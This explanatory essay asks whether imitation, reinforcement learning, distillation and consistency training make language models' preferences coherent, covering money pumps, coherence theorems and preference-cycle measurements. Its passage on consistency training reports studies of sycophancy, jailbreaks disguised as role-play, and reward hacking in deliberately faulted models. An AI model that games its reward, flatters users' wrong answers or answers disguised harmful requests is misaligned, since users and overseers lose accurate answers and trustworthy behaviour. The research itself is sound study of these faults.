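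The assistant might simply like agreeing to things, in which case it has done nothing wrong by its own standards. But if it wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs these inconsistently across comparisons, then it is giving away money it wants its owner to keep and has a reason to change. On this view, coherence arguments make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Grace expects the reformed agent to resemble the old one with less internal conflict. An agent that valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would probably settle on a value such as twelve, and would be unlikely to start valuing some exact sequence of trades.

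Grace names three ways such a force could act: the agent reforms its own preferences, the process that produces the agent favours coherence, or coherent agents outcompete the rest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives four conditions for the first. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth avoiding, the prospect of loss must move the agent toward coherence, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences.

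A base model in training fails at least two of these conditions. It loses nothing by having preference cycles, and it cannot change its own parameters, which the optimizer sets. The condition about motivation is problematic even for people, because someone with a preference cycle likes every swap in it and might conclude that the swaps were worth the money. Grace is unsure whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

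Grace does not claim that the force toward coherence is strong. People still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The force may not act at all on a creature that has behavioral tendencies but no preferences, which may be the right description of a base model.

### Avoiding exploitation with incomplete preferences

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the kind of result that the argument needs: if an agent's behaviour does not fit one global preference ordering, the agent must be following dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid such strategies. The results that people usually cite prove other things:

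| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | It does not mention exploitation |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It does not mention exploitation |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs only |
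| Dutch book | Beliefs that break the axioms of probability permit a sure loss | It concerns beliefs only |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money-pump arguments connect preferences with exploitation, but they need premises about how agents behave. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete, so Thornley focuses on attacking completeness.

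An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one of them will make the agent prefer that one. If it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a small improvement may not be enough. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you cannot choose between them, adding a dollar to the egg will probably not change that, although you would certainly rather have the egg and the dollar than the egg alone.

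These preferences look exploitable. You start with the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers to swap them for the album. You have no preference, so you may accept. The trader then offers to swap the album for the egg alone. Again you have no preference, and if you accept, you are a dollar poorer.

But you didn't have to accept either offer. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with the dollar, so under this rule you would keep the album rather than take the egg alone. That goes against none of your preferences, since you don't prefer the egg to the album.

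Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turns down X to choose between Y and Z later. It would do this only if at least one of them is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. That could go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so the agent would have kept X.

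An agent with a preference cycle may have to act against one of its preferences to follow the rule. The professor who has given up contract A for contract C would have to refuse contract B because it is worse than A, despite preferring B to C. This refusal stops the dean's money pump after one swap.

A teacher made up of many authors can produce a preferential gap without anyone designing one. Suppose half of the authors strongly prefer a Fabergé egg to a wedding album, the other half strongly prefer the album, and everyone likes money a little. A model that copies this mix exactly chooses the egg half the time, even if the egg comes with a dollar, because a dollar changes nobody's mind. But it always chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg alone.

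Within one conversation, this copy follows Thornley's rule without representing it. If it trades the egg and the dollar for the album, the writer it is imitating must be an album lover, and album lovers refuse to trade the album for the egg. When the two offers come in separate conversations, it accepts each one half the time, so it loses the dollar in one case out of four. Following the rule requires a record of what the agent turned down, and a new conversation usually begins without one.

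Two works from 2026 question the usual claim that maximizing expected utility protects an agent from dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity* show that under Savage's axioms, an option can tie in expected utility with one that is better in every possible case. For example, Savage's framework allows a lottery over all the positive whole numbers in which each number has probability zero. Suppose an improvement adds 1/n to the agent's utility if the number n comes up. It helps in every case, but the numbers up to a million have a combined probability of zero, so the expected gain is less than a millionth. The same reasoning works for any cutoff, so the expected gain is zero. The problem arises only with infinitely many outcomes and has little bearing on a model choosing among a few hundred options.

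### A theorem without trades

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a small result that involves no trader, money or resources. Their agent moves through a series of states, the outcome of each move is certain, and only the final state matters.

A courier drives a van among three towns, A, B and C, and can reach any of them from any other within an hour. Only the van's location at the end of the day matters. Suppose that in the last hour the courier always drives from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A, depending on where the van is. A courier in A could have ended the day in any town and chose B, so if this policy is optimal, no town is better than B. By the same reasoning, no town is better than C or better than A. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three towns are equally good places to end the day.

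Choices made earlier in the day lead to the same kind of constraint. The value of being in a state S at time t is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), taken over the states S′ that it can reach next.

If an agent sometimes chooses S over S′ and sometimes S′ over S at the same time t, its policy can be optimal only if the two states have equal value, V(S, t) = V(S′, t). The final states that the agent reaches from S and from S′ must then also be equally valuable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is optimal only for an agent indifferent between all final states if and only if such contradictions link all the final states. The result also holds approximately, since a nearly optimal agent can contradict itself only between options of nearly equal value.

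They reply to Shah that coherence always concerns utility over something in particular. The theorem is nontrivial because rewards come only at the end. If each step could carry its own reward, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards, which is Shah's construction again. They also acknowledge that the theorem assumes an agent with no memory apart from the current state, and that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

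The theorem also shows a loss that Thornley's rule does not prevent. Suppose a company runs 2,000 copies of an agent with a preferential gap between eggs and albums. Half of them choose between an album and an egg with a dollar, and take the album. The other half choose between an album and an egg alone, and take the egg. No copy has taken anything worse than what it turned down. Yet the company ends up with 1,000 albums and 1,000 eggs, when the opposite choices would have given it the same items plus $1,000. By Wentworth and Lorell's reasoning, the choices are optimal only if the album is worth at least as much as the egg with the dollar, and the egg alone is worth at least as much as the album, which would make the dollar worth nothing.

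Thornley is right that the agent avoids a sure loss in any sequence of trades it can foresee. But adding up the results of many separate choices, as the company and some kinds of training do, will still reveal waste.

The toy coherence theorem does not cover imitation, because cross-entropy has no term for a final state and the student's predictions do not change the text it trains on. Wentworth and Lorell remark that an incoherent system can still be a good optimizer if short-range objectives dominate. A student that copies a teacher's cyclic preferences is an example.

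### Who pays for the inconsistency

All of these arguments need someone or something to lose by the inconsistency, and a way for that loss to change the model. The possibilities differ a good deal:

| Situation | Who loses by a cycle | What the loss can change | Does training select on the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student imitates fixed text | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| An author trades in circles and writes about it | The author | What the author does and writes next | Only through later text |
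| An agent spends its owner's money | The owner | Whether the owner keeps using it | Only if the results reach a later training run |
| A developer keeps whichever saved model earns most | The developer | Which model survives | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning scores final wealth | The model, in score | The model's parameters | Yes |

Losses can change a model by reflection or by selection. In reflection, the agent notices that its choices conflict and revises them. If asked to review its answers within a conversation, a language model may point out that it chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and withdraw one of those choices. But the next conversation starts from the same parameters and can produce the same cycle. For the correction to last, the model must store it where later conversations will read it, or a developer must train the model on the corrected transcript.

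If the developer trains on corrected transcripts, the imitation loss will pass on the improvement, but the improvement comes from the reflection. It may also be smaller than it looks. If the model withdraws different answers in different conversations, a student trained on all the transcripts can end up with a weaker form of the original cycle, as with the authors who each repaired it differently.

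Selection removes a cycle that lowers the score, whether an optimizer adjusts the parameters or a developer discards the poorer versions. The model doesn't have to be aware of the cycle, or even have anything that deserves to be called a preference, so Grace's doubt about creatures without preferences has less force here. But selection acts only on losses that affect the score. If a training environment includes choices between A and B and between B and C, but never between C and A, the cycle doesn't lower the score there and can survive.

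Small losses are also hard to detect. Suppose a cycle costs an agent three cents per run while luck moves its earnings by about $10. A developer would have to average about 110,000 runs before the noise in the average shrank to three cents. *Agency and Coherence* argues that agents with no exploiters around them face a gentler pressure toward coherence, but that it adds up with enough training. Pure imitation exerts no such pressure, however long training lasts.

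Imitation selects parameters very strongly for prediction, so an efficient optimizer can still produce a model with incoherent preferences. Anyone who reads Yudkowsky's argument as a claim about all trained systems overlooks this, because they assume that a model's choices could waste whatever its training optimizes.

### What incoherence would mean for goals

If imitation alone leaves a model's preferences incoherent, coherence arguments give no reason to expect a base model to pursue the same goal in every conversation. Copies of the model might even undo one another's work. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles before another cuts everything outside the core business.

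The model could still pursue goals. A model that imitates a single author throughout a conversation can carry out that author's plan, and on a long task one conversation may be enough to do a lot of good or harm. The assistant built from the base model could also still be coherent, because later training can score outcomes that the imitation objective does not.

Even if a trained system were coherent, it might not have goals. Shah's twitching robot is perfectly coherent but isn't trying to achieve anything. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* suggests that how we model an advanced system's decision-making sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

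A system with incoherent preferences can also be consistent about what matters most. Let A, B and C be three ways of spending a budget, and let D be losing control of the budget. The three strict teachers disagree about A, B and C, but all rank D last. An exact copy's choices among A, B and C then form a cycle, but it chooses to keep control of the budget in every conversation.

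## Whether reinforcement learning and other objectives supply the missing pressure

Cross-entropy scores each answer separately, so it cannot tell a preference cycle from a ranking. An objective that scores several answers together can. Suppose a developer asks a student "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" in separate conversations, and takes away a point whenever the three answers form a cycle. If the student chooses A over B with probability p₁, B over C with probability p₂ and C over A with probability p₃, the chance of losing the point is

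p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

An exact copy of the three strict teachers has a probability of 2/3 on every pair, so it loses the point a third of the time. The derivative of the probability of losing the point with respect to p₁ is p₂ + p₃ − 1, so the pressure on the first answer depends on the other two.

Starting from 2/3, training lowers all three probabilities. If they stayed exactly equal, they would stop falling at one half, where the student answers at random and still completes a cycle a quarter of the time. But that balance is unstable. If one probability falls slightly below the others, training pushes it further down, and the student ends up with answers that never form a cycle. The penalty doesn't favour any particular ranking, so small chance differences early in training determine which one the student ends up with.

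### Thirty swaps

Reinforcement learning can also connect answers by letting the student lose money on a series of trades. Suppose the student is the exact copy and starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and keeps repeating this cycle, charging $1 per swap and renewing any offer the student refuses. The trader makes 30 offers, each in a new conversation that mentions what the student holds now but no earlier trades. The student accepts each offer with probability 2/3, so on average it makes 20 swaps, loses $20 and goes around the cycle more than six times.

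It would lose much less in a single conversation, where it imitates one teacher throughout. The teacher who ranks A first never swaps, the one who ranks C first stops after one swap, and the one who ranks B first stops after two. The average loss is $1.

Suppose a developer trains the student on all 30 offers, with the money left at the end as the reward. A policy gradient method runs many episodes (complete rounds of 30 offers), compares each result with the average, and makes the choices in the better episodes more likely. An episode with only 17 swaps ends $3 above average and contains more refusals than usual, so training on it makes refusing more likely.

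If the student has the same log-odds θ of accepting every offer, and p is the corresponding probability, its expected change in money is −30p. The derivative with respect to θ is

−30 × p × (1 − p)

which is −6.7 when p is 2/3. Cross-entropy has a gradient of zero at the same point. With a step size of 0.01, ten policy gradient updates lower p to 0.49, so the student now refuses most offers. After a hundred updates p is about 0.05, and the student loses about $1.40 per episode.

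Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the trained student to the starting model. If developers apply this penalty to each offer, the best odds of accepting are 2 × e^(−1/β), where 2 is the student's original odds.

| β | Probability of accepting | Average loss over 30 offers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | $18.63 |
| 1 | 0.42 | $12.72 |
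| 0.2 | 0.01 | $0.40 |

The student keeps accepting most offers if β is above 1.44. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more generally how maximising expected reward pushes a model toward a single outcome, while the KL penalty only holds it back.

The trained student may not have learned a ranking. Each swap costs $1 whether or not it belongs to a cycle, so "never pay to swap" is a perfect policy. The student might still choose A over B, B over C and C over A when the choices are free. It might also refuse to pay $1 for a swap that its owner would value at $10.

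The reward has to assign values to the goods to teach a ranking. Suppose A is worth $10 at the end, B is worth $5 and C is worth nothing. After the $1 fee, swapping C for B gains $4, swapping B for A gains $4, and swapping A for C loses $11. The best student accepts the first two swaps and refuses the third, which gives it the ranking A, B, C. Any fixed values would also discourage completing a cycle. The changes in value around it add up to zero, so the three fees leave the student $3 poorer, and at least one of the swaps must have lowered its score. However, the ranking comes from the reward and may match none of the teachers' rankings.

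### When the reward reaches a cycle

For this to work, the whole cycle has to occur within one episode. Suppose instead that three departments of a company each train the student on one swap, and each considers the incoming item worth $2 more than the outgoing one. Every one-swap episode scores $1 after the $1 fee, and training strengthens all three preferences in the cycle. If one episode included all three swaps and the company scored what it held at the end, it would have the original item and $3 less.

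The reward must also account for the loss. If a brokerage rewarded the student for each completed trade, training would raise its acceptance rate toward 100% and its average loss toward $30.

Finally, the student has to encounter the cycle during training. Suppose the only way to reach the trader is through a menu that the student opens once in 10,000 episodes. A training run of 1,000 episodes then has less than a 10% chance of including a visit, and without one the reward cannot change what the student does there.

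### Rewards for single answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning on single answers. They fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. No one exploits the language model's inconsistencies during this training, so any consistency it produces comes from the scores.

If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, the reward model scores tea 0.85 higher than coffee. An imitator recommends tea 70% of the time, whereas a student that maximises the score with no KL penalty recommends it every time.

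Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that giving each answer a single score forces a reward model's preferences to be transitive. This holds only among answers to the same prompt, because the reward model also reads the prompt and can give "A" different scores as an answer to "A or B?" and to "C or A?". A reward model fitted to the three strict teachers' choices can therefore score "A" above "B", "B" above "C" and "C" above "A", each on its own question. Reinforcement learning on those scores would strengthen the cycle by raising each preference from 2/3 to certainty. The dollar values above prevented this because A was worth $10 in every episode.

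Some researchers want reward models that can represent cycles, since groups of people have them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats Condorcet cycles as an obstacle to representing preferences with a reward model at all. Huang and colleagues split the log-odds of preferring one answer to another into two parts:

log-odds = (difference in score) + (cyclic part)

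In its simplest form, the cyclic part gives each answer a position on a clock face, and an answer beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. With A at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. No position on this clock beats all three, so if everyone prefers a fourth answer, D, to the others, the model needs the scores to represent that. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model improved on the ordinary kind by 1.23% in one comparison. This gain is small, so a single score per answer may work nearly as well on typical requests.

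They then train the language model toward a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no rival mix beats more than half the time. For the three strict teachers, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. So reinforcement learning can also preserve a disagreement, depending on the objective developers choose.

### Forward and reverse KL

Some objectives lie between imitation and reinforcement learning. They still score the student on agreement with a teacher, but on text that the student wrote. They also often reverse the KL divergence. Forward KL, which cross-entropy training minimises, averages over the teacher's answers and heavily penalises a student that gives some of them very little probability. Reverse KL is Σ q log(q/p), where q is the student's probabilities and p is the teacher's. It averages over the student's answers and heavily penalises any that the teacher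 would almost never give. The direction matters mainly when the student cannot match its teacher exactly.

*Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose probabilities have two peaks and a student that can have only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads out to cover both peaks, while under reverse KL it fits one closely. In a similar test, *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) found that reverse KL made the student more confident in the main peak than the teacher was.

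The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose one of the three teachers, picked at random, answers "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" in a single conversation, and each answer departs from the teacher's own ranking with some small probability. The student is limited in that it cannot use its earlier answers, so it has one fixed probability per question. It could match the average on each question, which gives it a cycle at about 2/3, or it could copy one teacher. The divergences for the whole conversation, in nats, are:

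| Teachers' slip rate | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cycle at about 2/3 | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| 1% | Copy of one teacher | 4.93 | 1.07 |
| 5% | Cycle at about 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5% | Copy of one teacher | 2.58 | 0.95 |

Forward KL favours the cycle at both slip rates. At 1%, reverse KL favours copying one teacher, because the cyclic student often gives three answers in a row that no teacher would give without slipping. At 5%, the teachers slip often enough that reverse KL favours the cycle too. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows more generally that reverse KL's preference for a single peak weakens as the teacher's probabilities spread out, and disappears if they spread far enough. But in that paper's experiments with large language models, the teacher's probabilities were not spread that far on average.

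So a limited student can become more coherent than its composite teacher through imitation alone, without losing money or having rankings in its objective. But this pressure depends on the questions appearing in the same conversation. If each question came in a separate conversation, the student could match 2/3 on each exactly, and both divergences would be zero.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. Developers usually combine it with reverse KL, but *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) explains that either direction of KL works. *Micius-Flash* (2026), for instance, describes a model that learned from four specialists by training on its own answers with forward KL.

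The result also depends on how the update is calculated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the student's sampled text as fixed when calculating how to change the student. Each answer then adapts to the ones before it, but earlier answers do not change to make later ones easier to match. In the example with 1% slips, the student ends up with probabilities of 0.66, 0.79 and 0.51, so it keeps a faint cycle and does not settle on one teacher.

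### Several specialists, one student

On-policy distillation became a common way to merge specialist models in 2026. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* gives the objective as a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from the student to each of more than ten experts. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging five experts this way to avoid a "see-saw effect", in which older merging methods improve one skill but damage another.

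The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the merged student with the best available teacher on twelve benchmarks. The student did better on eight. Its largest shortfall was 6.3 points on a web-browsing test, and on creative writing it scored 3.9 points lower than it had before the merger. The benchmarks test skill, so they do not show whether the student's preferences became more or less consistent.

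On-policy distillation looks a lot like reinforcement learning. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* that each token the student writes earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student copies its teacher exactly, this ratio is always one and the reward is always zero, even if the teacher's preferences are cyclic. Treating agreement with the teacher as a reward therefore adds no pressure toward coherence. By default, MiMo-V2-Flash's developers also reward the student for how well its finished answer does the task. This second reward could penalise a cycle if the cycle led to worse answers.

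These developers mostly send each question to one specialist. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists how to handle conflicts between experts among the decisions that each training update has to settle. If several teachers do score the same question, the choice of loss has a large effect. Suppose the three teachers follow their own rankings 99% of the time on every pair, and a different one, picked at random, scores each update on a question that arrives alone:

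| Training signal | Student's probability for each preference in the cycle |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.66 |
| Reverse KL | 0.82 |
| Only whether the teacher's probability is higher or lower | 0.99 |

Reverse KL averages the teachers' logits. When each teacher had a score for every option, this removed the cycle because one strong preference could balance two mild ones. These teachers are equally sure about every pair, so two always outweigh the third, and averaging logits makes the cycle stronger than averaging probabilities.

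The last row uses a method from Lin and colleagues, which gives each token a reward of +1 if the teacher considers it more likely than the student does, and −1 if less likely. With one teacher, this worked about as well as reverse KL, averaging 65.1 on mathematics tests for one pair of models, against 64.1 for reverse KL. But with conflicting teachers the method becomes a majority vote, which is how the three teachers produce a cycle. Lin and colleagues' version for several teachers has a safeguard. If the teachers disagree, the student follows the specialist for that subject, unless the specialist strongly conflicts with the others, in which case the reward is zero. A cycle that the student already had from pretraining could survive where the reward is zero.

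*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best student under reverse KL on whole answers follows the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, with a correction for what comes later in the answer. Suppose two teachers each split their answers evenly between holidays and budgets. They agree completely about holidays, but on budgets one recommends plan A with probability 0.9 and the other recommends plan B with probability 0.9. The best student writes about holidays 62.5% of the time, because it can match both teachers on that topic.

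This departs from consequence-blindness because the student writes the text and can lower its loss by steering toward text on which the teachers agree. Steering makes conflicts between the teachers come up less often but doesn't resolve them. Beam's developers treat the sampled text as fixed, which removes the benefit of steering.

### Penalising incoherence directly

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a more direct approach in *Revealed Rationality*, revised in August 2026. Without needing to know the right answers, a developer would give a model hypothetical bets and purchases, measure how far its answers are from fitting any consistent beliefs or preferences, and penalize that distance in training. Andrews describes three such penalties, each based on a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which a finite set of answers can come from a rational agent.

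The penalty for beliefs is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from the model's stated probabilities, per dollar of stakes. For "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?", it works out as

|P(rain) + P(dry) − 1| / 2

A model that gives both events a probability of 0.51 has a penalty of 0.01, and one that gives both 0.7 has a penalty of 0.2. The penalty depends on both answers, so reducing it adjusts each answer based on the other. With more events, linear programming can find the largest guaranteed profit.

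The penalty for preferences is based on shopping choices. Suppose tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and the model spends $10 on two teas and four coffees. Later the prices are swapped, and it spends $10 on four teas and two coffees. Each time, the basket it didn't choose would have cost only $8. The first purchase therefore implies that it prefers the coffee-heavy basket, and the second implies the opposite. This violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some utility function explains them all.

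Andrews measures how serious a violation is by how much every budget must shrink before the contradiction disappears. In this example the budgets must shrink to just under 80% of their original size, so the penalty is 0.2. This measure can miss a violation if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem with probability one, as long as the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and income given for that choice.

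The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model buys claims that pay out if it rains and claims that pay out if it stays dry. Suppose rain claims cost twice as much as dry ones, and the model buys enough to receive $50 if it rains and $40 if not. If the model is risk-averse, this choice makes sense only if it assigns rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. When the prices are equal, it buys enough to receive $45 if it rains and $50 if not, which makes sense only if it assigns dry weather at least the same probability as rain. No single probability of rain fits both choices. The penalty is 0.1 because the contradiction disappears once the test ignores payout differences of 10% or less.

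These penalties would add the cross-prompt terms that cross-entropy lacks, but Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough. A model can avoid the first penalty by giving every basic outcome the same probability, and the second by always spending half its money on each good. Both models are consistent but of little use, so a developer would have to combine the penalties with other training signals.

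Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because different roles may reasonably have different beliefs. For a model that imitates many authors, this would encourage each character to be coherent without requiring the characters to agree. The penalty would still apply across rewordings of the same problem within a role.

*Revealed Rationality* does not train a model with these penalties, but it cites related training results. Chandak and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events, and its forecasts became more consistent with one another even though the reward did not measure consistency. That fits the theorem about scoring rules, since accurate forecasts of real events have to be coherent. Kim and colleagues instead reduced one kind of inconsistency by training on a loss that targets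 it directly. Both studies concern beliefs, which can be checked against facts, whereas no comparable facts determine whether a model should prefer A to B.

### Consistency training

Another family of methods trains a model to respond consistently. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from adopting a user's mistaken opinion and from answering harmful requests disguised as role-play or in some other way. They recorded the model's answer to a plain question, then added a distraction, such as "I like answer A", and trained the model by cross-entropy to give its original answer anyway. A second method instead trained the model to have similar internal activity on the two prompts.

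Both methods made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt users' wrong answers, without lowering their scores on ordinary knowledge questions. Training on answers worked better against disguised requests.

The loss here is plain cross-entropy, and the data link the prompts, since the answer to one prompt becomes the target for another. But the method links only different versions of the same question. It would train a student to choose A over B even after a user praises B, but it would not connect "A or B?" to "B or C?". A student with a preference cycle would keep the cycle, and users would find it harder to change its choices.

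Africa and Mani (2026) found something similar with other kinds of bad behaviour in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to make 108 test models, then applied seven consistency methods. Training models to match their internal activity across prompts reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) by 55 percentage points on average, but increased sycophancy (here, agreement with users' wrong answers) by 19 points. Across the methods that generate new training answers, only 25% of runs reduced sycophancy, while 72% reduced emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

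The two studies disagree about sycophancy because they started from different models. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered plain questions well, so their own answers made good training targets. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic and passed this on in training. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies between samples or wordings and reinforces behaviour that stays the same. But in their comparison runs, training models on their own answers without any selection also reduced reward hacking, so the change in training text may explain much of the reduction seen with consistency training.

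Neither study measured preference cycles, but one method that Africa and Mani tested could strengthen them. It samples three answers to each question and trains the model on the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Applied to an exact copy of the three strict teachers, it would select "A" as the answer to "A or B?" unless all three samples were "B", which happens one time in 27. A student trained on the selected answers would follow each preference in the cycle with probability 0.96 instead of 0.67. It would give the same answer to a repeated question much more often, and if someone asked the three questions in separate conversations, its answers would form the cycle 89% of the time.

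## Whether models' choices fit one ranking or several

Researchers can test a model for preference cycles without knowing how it was trained. They ask it to choose between two options at a time, each pair in a separate conversation, and check whether one ranking accounts for the answers. Two groups that did this seem to disagree. One found that large models choose almost as if they had a single utility function, while the other found that a single ranking could not explain models' choices and that several rankings often predicted them better.

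### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, swapped the order of the options, and in most experiments asked each question ten times. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, they started with a random selection and then added pairs that looked close in value or contained outcomes they had rarely tested.

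They fitted the answers with a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ, and

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. As with the Bradley–Terry model, the more probable choice on every pair follows a single ranking, here the ranking by μ. But Thurstone's model, as they used it, also lets a chooser be more erratic about some outcomes than about others.

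Cycles became rarer as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices not used to fit them. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, so the trend applies to expected utility as well as transitivity.

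In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend when models had to act on their choices. They asked 20 newer models to pick one of two questions and answer it, or to pick one of two work tasks and start on it. On the questions, more capable models tended to have lower rates of cycles (correlation −0.67). Goldstein, a co-author of the paper, had previously argued that next-word predictors can never be ideally rational.

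These low cycle rates do not show that imitation pushes models toward coherence. Nearly everyone would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid hit the Earth, so an exact copy of a very mixed crowd would also have few cycles on a list like this. Also, Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, and Wang and colleagues had no base models for comparison.

One finding in *Utility Engineering* is a clue to where the preferences come from. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. But developers also post-train their assistants to behave in similar ways, which could have the same effect.

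### Option order and wording

Critics of *Utility Engineering* pointed out that some models' answers depended heavily on which option came first. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick something. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever of the two was option A. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They therefore averaged each pair over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Utilities fitted to these averages predicted the models' other choices much better.

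The reply is convincing for strong preferences, but averaging can hide weak ones. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing the car are 1 before any effect of order, and whichever option comes first gets an extra 5. The model then picks the car 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 50.8%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the preference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing the car.

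The example also doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent or has a preferential gap, because the sums are too far apart. An offer of $3,100 would help, since an indifferent model would take it in either order.

When counting cycles, Wang and colleagues argue by contrast that a model whose choices form a cycle is incoherent whether the cycle comes from its values or from a habit of picking the first option. Because they randomize the order of the options, a model that always picked the first one would have as many cycles as a model that chose at random. When they left out the models with the strongest order effects, the correlation between capability and cycles on the questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. On the work tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from capable models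 being less affected by the order of the options.

Wording is a harder problem. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels of their questions, and placed the questions after long stretches of programming work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave highly correlated utilities across these changes. But the changes preserved the questions' meaning, and critics doubted that the models understood the questions as intended. Someone asked to choose between "600 people in one country are saved" and "500 people in another are saved" might take this as a choice between two pieces of good news rather than a decision about who dies.

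One critic reran some of the questions about saving lives and spelled out in each option that the other group would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. This casts doubt on the paper's best-known claim, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The first author replied that the original questions were deliberately about the state of the world that each piece of news implied, so the new wording described different states. The first author also conceded that the models do not have a single utility function for all circumstances, since their exchange rates between lives moved closer to equal when they could reason before answering.

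This criticism doesn't undermine the low cycle rate, because a model's choices can fit a ranking under each wording even if the rankings differ. But a model whose ranking changes with the wording is coherent only within each kind of context. A model trained to imitate text might well behave this way, because different wordings resemble the writing of different people.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

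A single ranking can fail to explain a set of choices even if the choices contain no cycle. Suppose the first of the three strict teachers, who ranks the options A, B, C, gives 60% of the answers, and the second, who ranks them B, C, A, gives the other 40%.

| Choice | First teacher (60%) | Second teacher (40%) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | yes | no | 0.6 |
| B over C | yes | yes | 1.0 |
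| A over C | yes | no | 0.6 |

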